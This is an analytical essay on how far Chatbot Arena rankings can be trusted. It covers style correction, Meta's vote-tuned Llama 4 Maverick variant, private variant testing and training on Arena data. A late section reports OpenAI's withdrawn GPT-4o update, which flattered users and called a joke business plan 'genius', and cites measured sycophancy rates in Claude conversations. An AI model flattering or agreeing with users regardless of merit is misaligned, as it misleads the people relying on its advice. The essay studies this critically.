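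Supporters of style correction reply that a model's style is easier to change than its knowledge. A user who finds a capable model too terse can ask it for more detail, but no instruction will make a weak model prove a theorem beyond its ability. In the AlpacaEval experiment, one sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by more than 40 percentage points, which supports the first part of this argument, that style is easy to change. If a score moves that easily, a developer can climb the ranking without improving the model, and a buyer who trusts the score will pay for presentation rather than ability.

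Each argument is sound for its own purpose, but neither justifies using one ranking for everything. The corrected score suits someone comparing capabilities or planning to set the format themselves. It is a poor guide to what people like in an assistant, because the correction removes some of those preferences. The style coefficients are a better guide, though they don't separate a preference for length from a preference for fuller content.

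Style control also cannot make voters better judges of correctness. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a 2024 commentary, quotes a speaker who thought Arena was a good guide to helpfulness and tone on simple prompts but not to complex reasoning or code. If two answers have the same form and a voter can't tell which program works, correcting for style doesn't make the vote a better measure of correctness. The article points to Arena's harder categories and private human evaluations as alternatives, though it describes both as imperfect.

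### What randomised changes would settle

An experiment could measure the effect of form directly by changing it at random while keeping the content the same. This is easy to do with formatting, because the site could show some visitors an answer with its headings and bold text and others the same words as plain text. Any difference in win rate would be an effect of the formatting, with no need to adjust for the model or the prompt.

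Length is harder to change without changing the content. An experiment could pad an answer with sentences that only restate it. If one standard deviation of added length gained 10 points instead of 43, most of the current length coefficient would reflect fuller content or other differences, and Arena should deduct far less. If the padding gained the full 43, the present correction would be about right. A third version with added explanation would show how much visitors value useful extra length.

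Such a trial would not need many votes. The site could randomly show either the shorter or the longer version of an answer, one standard deviation apart in length, against another model's answer. About 25,000 battles would be enough to estimate the length coefficient to within roughly 0.05, or 9 Arena points. The text leaderboard has averaged about 7,000 votes a day since 2023, so this would take less than four days.

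LMSYS announced plans in August 2024 to run randomised trials of length and formatting. LMArena's work on tone eight months later was still observational, and no such trial appears in Arena's changelog from July 2025 to October 2026. Dubois and colleagues set the length of answers themselves, but their judge was a language model, and their longer answers could also contain more information. Their results therefore can't show how much length alone affects the votes of Arena's visitors.

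## Checking whether a model was tuned for voters: the Llama 4 case

Style control works the same way whether or not a developer tuned the model to win votes, and outsiders can rarely tell. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, is an unusually well-documented case. Arena published answers from the version that had won the votes, Meta released a different version under the same name, and Meta's chief executive later discussed the tuning.

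### What happened in April 2025

Meta released Maverick on 5 April 2025 as an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put Maverick in second place, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

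People could not download the experimental version. Meta described it in small print as "optimized for conversationality", which TechCrunch reported first, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta had therefore disclosed that the version was experimental, but it used that version's score to advertise a different version as good value for money.

Arena had responded by 8 April, in a statement that the independent AI researcher Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it would update its policies. It also wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customised for human preference. The Verge pointed out that Meta had not broken an explicit rule.

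By 12 April, the released version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop of 30 places doesn't show how many more votes the experimental version won, because many models had nearly equal scores.

At the end of April, Arena published another reply, to critics of private testing on the site. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) quotes Arena's statement that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases publicly. The experimental Maverick was an exception, since its score appeared on the public leaderboard although outsiders could not get the model. In *Our response*, Arena also planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants before release, and to mark the models it had retired from battles. Neither step would show readers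 that a ranked version differs from the product.

### Meta's explanations

Meta first presented the high score as a by-product. Ashley Gabriel, a spokesperson, told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one, optimised for chat, "also performs well on LMArena".

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, was firmer in denying a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions used in standard tests, which he called "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to companies still setting up the new models on their systems. His denial doesn't address whether Meta tuned a version for Arena's voters.

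Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview a few weeks later that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of Arena, and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was arguing that such rankings are easy to game and that Meta preferred to follow what people did in its own products, so he had a reason to make the tuning sound simple. But his admission is credible because it reflected badly on a score his company had advertised. It is the best evidence that Meta tuned the experimental version to win votes, though it doesn't show how Meta did this or whether the team trained on Arena's own data.

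Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He also said that Zuckerberg was upset, lost confidence in those involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

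LeCun was openly critical of Meta and was leaving to found his own company, so his account of the motives calls for some caution. The main fact in his account, that Meta used one version for Arena and another elsewhere, was already public in April 2025. His quoted remarks don't name Arena or show that Meta trained on test questions.

### The two versions on the same prompts

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used the battles that Arena published to compare the experimental version of Maverick with the released one. They gave the released version the same prompts and paired the two versions' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as enthusiasm.

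Their measure, called strength, is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. They set chance agreement at one half, so kappa equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of those verdicts that went to the experimental version. The product then simplifies to

strength = share of pairs where the experimental version showed more of the trait − share where the released version did

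This is the same kind of margin that Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated for agreeableness. Findeis and colleagues also calculated it for 10,000 English conversations from Arena, dating from June to August 2024, with the voter's preferred answer in place of the experimental version. In percentage points, the two sets of margins are:

| Trait | Experimental minus released Maverick | Preferred minus rejected answer, Arena 2024 |
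|---|---|---|
| More verbose | +97 | +16 |
| More bold and italic text | +96 | – |
| More enthusiastic | +95 | – |
| Engages more actively with the user | +95 | – |
| More personal pronouns | +94 | – |
| More concise | −75 | −9 |
| More formal language | −37 | – |
| Keeps more strictly to the requested format | −14 | – |
| More avoidant tone | −7 | −7 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −3 | −5 |

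The experimental version was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. Differences between two chatbots are rarely this consistent, and these two had the same name and came out at about the same time. The dashes mark traits that were not among the five strongest in either direction in the 2024 votes, so their margins there should be between about −3 and +10.

The signs agree wherever both columns have a figure, so the experimental version differed from the released one in ways that voters already rewarded. Tuning for votes would produce this pattern, but tuning for lively conversation in general might too. The experimental version was almost always the more enthusiastic of the two, though any preference voters had for enthusiasm was too small to make the list.

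Emojis were the difference people noticed most. The Decoder reports that the published battles contain many of them, and Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon found the released version lacked them. But emojis probably won few votes by themselves, since their coefficient in Arena's regression was close to zero that same month, so they are better evidence of a change in the model's character than of why it won.

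It is less clear whether the experimental version was also less accurate. Findeis and colleagues test for factual correctness, but it is not among the five highest or five lowest traits in the Maverick comparison. Its margin should therefore be no lower than about −3, so the judge did not find the experimental version clearly less correct on balance. However, a language model without an answer key can easily miss errors, especially in long, confident answers. The −14 for keeping to the requested format is firmer evidence of a drawback, because a judge can check the format against the prompt.

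Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data and so competes with free votes, is much more critical. In its example, someone asks the experimental version what time it is and gets bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer. The company also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure covers the leaderboard in general, so it can't show that Maverick won votes with wrong answers.

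The source of the differences is also uncertain. Findeis and colleagues had no access to the experimental model and generated the released model's answers themselves. If Meta had given the experimental version standing instructions to be chatty, part of the gap would come from those instructions rather than from training. The effect is the same for someone reading the leaderboard, but customers could copy the instructions, not the training.

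### Is the ranked version the one on sale?

The easiest check on any model is to compare its exact name on the leaderboard with the name on the developer's price list or download page, looking for additions such as "experimental", "preview" or a date. Arena listed the Maverick that came second as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The announcement's footnotes are also worth reading. Willison admitted to The Verge that he had been impressed by the second-place ranking and had missed the small print.

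If the ranked version differs from the released one, the score isn't for the released product. "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on," Willison complained. But the difference doesn't prove that the developer tuned the ranked version for voters, because a preview may be an earlier or later stage of the same model.

If the model on the leaderboard has the same name as the released one, it could still have been tuned for voters. Had Meta released the experimental version of Llama 4, the names would have matched and the tuning would have been the same. Models with the same name can also behave differently, because a company that hosts a model can set it up badly, as Al-Dahle said had happened with Llama 4.

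Meta no longer relies on the score in its product material. The benchmark table on its *Llama 4* page lists Maverick's results on tests of knowledge, coding and image understanding, such as 80.5 on the knowledge test MMLU Pro, but no Arena score.

### Does its rank fall under style control?

The experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth place when The Decoder switched on style control in April 2025. Its score dropped from 1,417 to 1,307, but the 110-point difference doesn't measure how much its style had helped it, because style control changes the other models' scores too.

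If a model falls in rank when the leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting, some of its votes were associated with those features. The fall doesn't show that the developer intended this, since GPT-4o-mini and Claude also moved several places in 2024 because of the way they normally wrote. The Decoder wrote that other developers were probably using similar strategies, which would make a fall relative to their models harder to detect.

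The Maverick case also shows how much the check can miss. Style control still left the experimental version in fifth place, while the released version came 32nd. If the four style features explained most of that gap, the experimental version should have fallen much further. It may have had other appealing qualities that the regression leaves out, such as engagement with the user, or the tuning may have improved the substance of its answers. It also dropped when LMArena corrected for tone and emojis as well, so tone may explain part of the remaining gap.

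Anyone relying on style control alone would have concluded that most of Maverick's strength was genuine. A large fall under style control is therefore a reason to look closer, but a small one is only weak evidence that a model wasn't tuned for voters.

### Is it higher on Arena than on tests with right answers?

Tests with an answer key are harder to win by charm. If a model ranks far higher with voters than on such tests, it may be pleasing people in ways unrelated to its ability. For Maverick, the places in spring 2025 were:

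| Ranking | Version | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, uncorrected | Experimental | 2nd |
| Arena, style control | Experimental | 5th |
| Arena, 12 April | Released | 32nd |
| Epoch AI's index of test results | Released | 15th of 101 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page and gives the model's rank at release. On another index, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the released version scored 49 points, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but one point behind GPT-4o and four behind DeepSeek V3. These are good results, but they don't support ranking the model second in the world.

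The check has a serious gap here, because outsiders could test only the released version, and the experimental one may have done better or worse on the same questions. Released Maverick, which both Arena and the test makers ranked, placed higher on Epoch's index than it did with voters, the opposite of what tuning for voters would suggest. That fits Zuckerberg's statement that Meta had not tuned the released version for Arena, although rankings on lists that include different models are only roughly comparable.

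A model can also earn a high Arena rank despite mediocre test results. Visitors ask for stories, advice and explanations, and a model that writes these well deserves its votes even if it is average at mathematics. By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on Arena in late April 2025, yet it processed more text that month than any other model on OpenRouter, a service through which companies switch between models. Willison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy both considered such usage figures a useful additional measure, though price and the habits of a few large customers also affect the figures.

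The tests also have weaknesses. When Artificial Analysis changed its grading to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A", the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 points, though the model itself had not changed. Training on test questions, which Meta denied, would raise a model's test results and so hide that it got more votes than its ability warranted. Results also depend on which test is used. On comprehension questions about stories roughly 120,000 tokens long, Maverick answered 28% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91%, a weakness that short questions on Arena would not reveal.

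### Do its answers change character between versions?

Anyone with access to two versions can send both the same few dozen prompts and compare the answers. Using the same prompts matters because a model will sound more cheerful when writing a birthday poem than when explaining tax law. Length, bold text and emojis are easy to count. A second reader who doesn't know which version wrote which answer judges enthusiasm or praise more fairly than the person who suspects a change.

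Some change in a model's character between versions is normal. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Arena prompts to successive versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini released over about a year, and compared each answer with one from GPT-4o. The GPT models' character changed more between versions than Claude's or Gemini's. On some traits, including how much the models compliment the user, the three families became more alike. A Gemini model judged the comparisons, and the researchers found that this affected the results somewhat, but too little to change the main trends.

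A change in a model's character can be evidence of tuning for voters if the change is one voters reward and has no better explanation. In most cases, the change can be explained by a newer model replacing an older one, but that explanation was not available for Maverick. Changes that please voters also often have other purposes. For example, Meta reports that Llama 4 refuses under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Fewer refusals should win votes, but Meta says its aim is political balance.

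Odd changes can also have causes other than trying to please. Findeis and colleagues recount that in 2026 OpenAI traced its models' tendency to bring up goblins to flawed personality training. The check can show that something changed, but usually only the developer has the information needed to explain why.

Even when a developer admits to tuning a model for voters, the tuning doesn't explain the whole score. Meta tested as many as 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, according to one critical study, and choosing the best of many variants raises the score even if none of them was tuned for voters.

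### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it flattered and agreed with users too much. The case shows how a developer can make a model more sycophantic by training it on users' approval. It is not evidence of tuning for Arena, because the feedback came from ChatGPT users, not from leaderboard votes.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each of which scores answers differently. In its 25 April update, it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Willison's *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"* quotes the company's explanation that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

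OpenAI presented this as its belief, not as the result of an experiment that removed one change at a time. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company thought that together they had caused the sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this was true in general.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. One user then posted that ChatGPT had called his joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and encouraged him to put $30,000 into it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

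A thumbs-up rates a single answer, whereas an Arena vote compares two, but users give both before they have acted on the advice. The trials are more like Arena because they compare people's reactions to two models, and they did not reveal the problem. A sycophantic model can therefore still do well with the public, and none of the four checks above tests directly for sycophancy.

The most direct test is to present a model with a bad plan or a false claim and see whether it objects. Developers can check for the same behavior on a larger scale in real conversations. In a 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance (also quoted by Willison), Anthropic reported that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of such conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, so a low average can hide much higher rates on the subjects where users may most want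 reassurance. To link such figures to votes, a developer would have to publish sycophancy rates, measured the same way, and Arena scores for successive versions of a model.

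## Estimating what private testing and leaderboard data add to a score

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena released in April 2025 and later published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that Arena gave a few large developers an unfair advantage. These developers could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before Llama 4. Arena also showed these developers' models to visitors more often, which gave them more data on what visitors ask and like, and it stopped using many models without an announcement.

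Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and others are at Princeton, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. The study began after Cohere's researchers noticed that one of their models appeared in few battles. Having models on the leaderboard gave the team data that most outsiders lack, but also a reason to want the rules changed. Arena has a financial interest too, since it now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.

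### What the audit counted

The audit covers about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. Arena removes private variants from the data it releases, so the team also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards battles that include this question, so they did not affect the ranking.

The answers suggested that 27 variants came from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. These counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who made it and 14 other variants could not be matched to a developer. But private testing was clearly common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports a total of more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

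The audit's figures for unequal sampling exaggerate the usual gap between developers. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, compared with a peak of 3.3% for the small developer Reka. The OpenAI figure is 34 battles out of 100 on the day after GPT-4.5's release, when a new model needs votes quickly. A sample of 100 has an error of about 9 percentage points either way, and picking each developer's highest day biases the figures upward. The Google model was a private variant, though, so a third of that day's sampled battles went to testing an unreleased model.

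More battles make a model's score more precise and give its developer more data, but they don't directly raise the score, because the regression corrects for how often Arena picks each pairing. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, counting each battle once for each of its two models. The 83 open-weight models, which often have restrictive licences, together received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

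The remaining 61.4% of the data went to about 119 proprietary models. Per model, they received about 1.4 times as much data as the open-weight models and 2.4 times as much as the open-source ones. The gap between developers is larger, since a company with many models collects data from all of them. A developer that runs its own model also sees every prompt sent to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have only the public data or the 20% of the model's battles that Arena would share on request.

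Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This happened slightly more often to open models (88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models) than to proprietary ones (80%).

Retiring a model can distort scores if visitors' requests change afterwards. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a multilingual model retired early would miss the battles that suited it best. Singh and colleagues showed with four invented models that retiring one halfway through such a shift can reorder all four. In their example, one model wins 90% of its battles against another on one type of task and 20% on the other, a far sharper reversal than most real models would show. This shows that the problem can occur, but not how many points real models have lost because of it.

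### Luck and real differences in the best of many

Private testing can raise a score even if no variant is better than the rest. Suppose a developer submits ten variants that visitors like equally, and each score has a typical error of 10 points. The audit's formula gives the error as 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so a 10-point error corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant. The highest of ten random errors is on average 1.54 times the typical error, so the top score is about 15 points too high on average. With 50 variants, the multiple is 2.25 and the top score is about 22 points too high.

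Real variants differ in how much visitors like them. If s is the standard deviation of these real differences, e the typical error and c the multiple for the number of variants, then

expected gain of the top scorer over the average variant = c × √(s² + e²)

A share e² / (s² + e²) of this gain is luck, and the rest is real. New votes on the chosen variant remove the luck but leave the real part, because visitors do prefer that variant to the average one. With an error of 10 points, the gains are:

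| Variants tested | No real differences | Real spread of 10 points | Real spread of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 luck | 11 luck, 11 real | 7 luck, 28 real |
| 27 | 20 luck | 14 luck, 14 real | 9 luck, 36 real |
| 50 | 22 luck | 16 luck, 16 real | 10 luck, 40 real |

When the variants differ more, the total gain is larger but less of it is due to luck, since a variant that visitors like much better needs little luck to come first. Testing several variants could even put a developer ahead of a stronger rival. If its average variant is 20 points weaker than the rival's only submission, the best of ten variants with a real spread of 20 points would still be about 8 points ahead, even after new votes have removed the luck.

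If Arena keeps the private votes in the score, the luck from private testing shrinks slowly. After 3,000 votes in private testing and 2,000 after release, 60% of it would remain. Reducing it to 10% would take 27,000 votes after release. If Arena counted only the votes after release, none of it would remain.

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants were tested privately or how much they differ. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many private attempts could lie behind a published lead that still counts as statistical evidence. That number depends on how similar the variants' scores are, because near-identical variants provide fewer chances of a high score by luck. In the paper's scenarios, 27 related variants require the same caution as 5 to 19 independent ones.

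To pass the usual 5% threshold, a lead has to exceed about 1.6 standard errors in a single test, but 2.3 to 2.8 with 5 to 19 independent attempts. If two models had 3,000 votes each, the lead needed would rise from about 15 Arena points to between 21 and 25. Even a lead that passes shows only that at least one of the developer's variants beats the rival, not necessarily the one it published.

Yang and Chen mainly used tests where all models answer the same questions, so related models tend to make the same mistakes. On Arena, each variant gets its own prompts and voters, so the errors should be closer to independent and luck should play a larger part. Even without private testing, many small leads are weak evidence that one model is better than another. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used fixed tests, Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads over the next model down lacked statistical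 support even before correcting for hidden attempts.

### Two pairs of real submissions

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score's interval extended about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, a gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance in over a quarter of such trials.

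The result therefore matches the calculation. It doesn't show that Arena's scores are less reliable than their intervals suggest, but a developer who published only the higher score would still benefit from luck. The intervals imply a typical error of about 11 points, so the 10 points assumed in the table are realistic for a new model.

The second pair was two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in appeal. At face value, it implies a real spread of about 24 points, close to the last column of the table. But one pair is very weak evidence for a spread, and Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of what they obtained, so the pair may differ more than most.

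### Training on Arena data

Private testing also gives a developer prompts to learn from. In Cohere's tests, testing three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts it collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help with new battles because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how much Arena data add to a score, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text. They trained each copy for 1,300 steps on batches of 128 examples. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. They also tested the copies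 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test whose questions are unlike Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms, and most of the gain came from the first 30%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, with no steady trend. The Arena data therefore improved the model's performance on Arena-style prompts but not its general knowledge.

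Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one test instead of skills that carry over to others. The experiment doesn't establish this, because MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has become better at explaining, drafting or following a complicated request. A fairer comparison would use open-ended prompts from outside Arena. The experiment also varied only the share of Arena data, so it can't separate the benefit of knowing what visitors ask from the benefit of copying the kind of answer that Arena's stronger models give.

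Under Arena's formula, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% equals roughly 200 points, but the gain in visitors' votes would probably be smaller. The judge was a language model, and such judges favor long answers more than people do. A small model with little other training of this kind also has more to gain than the polished models at the top of the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues think the experiment underestimates the gain, because some companies have far more Arena data than the experiment used. No one has tested either view by submitting the three copies to Arena.

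### Arena's reply

Arena accepted some of the recommendations but disputed several of the claims, mainly the size of the gain from private testing. The first version of the audit put the gain at more than 100 points, which Arena traced to a simulation that drew scores at random with an arbitrarily chosen spread. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

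The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are close. By the audit's formula, a score based on 3,000 votes has a typical error of 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high. The revised audit gives 17.7 points, using an approximation that overestimates the gain. Neither figure allows for ties, which make scores less variable. If about a third of battles are ties, as in the older public data, the gain falls to 11 or 12 points, almost exactly Arena's estimate.

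The disagreement is about how much the variants really differ. The revised audit assumes these differences have a spread of 20 points and calculates a gain of about 56 points from 50 variants. The exact expectation is about 47 points, of which only 4 are due to luck. Arena can still object that nobody has measured the spread. It also argues that any large gain must come from "substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But Arena's figure of 11 points leaves out the part of the gain that would remain after new votes.

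The revised text partly answers the original criticism. The main discussion now reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, and an appendix separates luck from real differences. However, a summary of the same results still gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants. With only the audit's 20-point spread and 3,000 votes, testing 10 variants would add about 32 points.

Arena pointed out that the audit had left out the intervals for the identical copies' scores, and that these intervals overlap. The revised version includes them. Arena is right that the scores show no difference in performance, but Singh and colleagues' point that a developer can benefit from chance is still true.

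Arena also objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one leaves out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. In the revised audit, open-weight and open-source models together account for 38.6% of the data, so the two sides now differ little on this point, though the revised abstract still emphasizes how much of the data went to OpenAI and Google.

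Whether Arena favoured large developers is still disputed. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that every developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Some of these tests were the audit's own experiments, so they are weak evidence of what Cohere knew earlier. Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants. This suggests that the earlier policy was unclear, which supports the complaint that some developers didn't know they could do so.

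Arena objected that the training experiment measured results on ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation shows that the test ranks different models much as voters do, but not that training which doubles a model's win rate on ArenaHard would also double it on Arena. The claim that training on Arena data greatly increases the votes a model wins therefore remains unproven.

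Arena defended the unequal sampling by saying that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers. This explains part of the gap, but the developers of the best models still get the most data for building their next ones. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the NeurIPS website still gives the data shares and the 27 variants but no longer names the companies. Neither side's figures cover deliberate vote manipulation, a separate risk that other researchers have studied.

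### The rules as of 2026

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rules were:

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score | Only the developer receives the results for an unreleased model, and it may withdraw the model during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants, as far as Arena's system allows |
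| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such requirement |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with extra battles for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models | A public list exists |

Arena thus adopted the last recommendation and moved towards fairer sampling, but it rejected the two that would limit selection most directly. The list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The sampling rule is newer, and under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a model's chance of appearing still rose with its score and with the uncertainty in that score.

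The most relevant change for selection is that Arena now marks a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer tested it anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena first proposed this only for developers who tested more than ten models in parallel, and would have required 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers every privately tested model but gives no number of votes. A July 2026 copy of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps both the label and the permission to test several variants.

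The label tells readers that luck may have affected a score but doesn't remove its effect, since the wording implies that the earlier votes still count. Arena could drop those votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month, though it gave no reason.

Arena has also tightened its rules on prerelease models. A developer may now launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ. That rule should prevent a repeat of the confusion over Llama 4, but a developer can still choose the most popular of 27 variants and release it.

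Data access has changed less. In its 2026 policy, Arena promises that at least a fifth of battles will involve only public models, so private variants could appear in up to four fifths. Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. In mid-2025 it promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, but its 2025 and 2026 policies mention only "a fraction of the data".

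### Selecting for appeal

When a developer picks the variant with the highest score, it also picks whatever earned that variant its votes. Suppose 27 variants are equally capable, but their typical lengths have a standard deviation of half a unit on Arena's length scale. At 43 points per unit, the variants' real scores would have a standard deviation of about 21 points. With a measurement error of 10 points, the winning variant would gain about 39 points from length alone, and new votes would not remove them.

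Style control would remove most of that gain, but a developer who chose by the corrected score would still favour qualities the correction misses, such as agreement with the user. Private testing can therefore make a model more pleasing without making its answers more correct, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

Better answers also win votes, so some of the gain will usually be a real improvement. If quality and style contributed equally and independently to the differences between variants, each would account for half of the lasting gain. In practice, style's share may well be larger, because late variants of a model usually share most of their knowledge and differ in the final stages of training, which shape tone, length and readiness to refuse. But Singh and colleagues did not measure these features, and developers don't normally publish rejected variants' answers.

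Arena published answers from the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, but without answers from the other variants, nobody can tell how much of the model's style came from selection and how much from training. Training probably had more influence, since selection can only choose from what training has produced.

Arena doesn't regard this as a flaw. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it called helping models fit the preferences of millions of people "a positive thing". That defence is fair if the score measures popularity, but weaker if readers take the score as a measure of ability, as developers' advertising often encourages them to do.

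Selection is less of a problem for studying what people like than for ranking models. It can inflate a model's score, but each vote still records a visitor's choice between two answers, and researchers estimate the effects of length or refusals from those choices. These effects could still become harder to measure if every developer kept only its longest and friendliest variants, because the data would then contain few short or reserved answers for comparison.

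Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of all variants. This would help separate style from other kinds of appeal, especially if Arena gave each score with and without style control. To detect flattery or confident errors, researchers would also need the rejected variants' answers, or their results on tests with known right answers.

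## Testing the findings on other voters and in experiments

The effects measured so far come mostly from the votes of people who chose to visit Arena. Other people may want something different from an assistant, so researchers have collected votes from other groups. A vote also doesn't show how an answer affected the person who liked it. To study this, researchers have run experiments that vary how much an assistant agrees with its user.

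### Who votes on Arena

Arena publishes far more about its prompts than about its voters. The voters choose to visit and aren't paid. The fields that LMArena lists for its 2025 data release don't include their age, occupation or country. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) says that the site's users lean heavily towards the technical community. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025) likewise argues that open voting sites probably attract too many tech-savvy people. Both groups run competing leaderboards, and neither presents a survey of Arena's visitors. Their guess is plausible, though, since about a quarter of Arena's prompts concern code.

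LMArena classifies 18% of recent prompts as multi-turn, so roughly four in five first votes come after a single question and its two answers.

Some visitors also seem to be testing the models rather than looking for help. They ask questions they can already answer, like the riddle about the girl's sisters in LMArena's post on tone. LMArena has no category for test questions, so it is unclear how common they are. The word-for-word repeats of old prompts in the audit's data could be stock test questions or plain greetings. Testers may be better at spotting mistakes because they know the answer, but they don't face the consequences of the advice they vote for.

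### HUMAINE, a paid panel

Prolific recruits paid participants for online studies, and its HUMAINE project uses them to compare chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), by Prolific staff members Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, describes the method. Participants earn £9 an hour and choose a topic from their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. The site sends each message to two anonymous models at once. Participants can vote only after three turns, and the median conversation has six.

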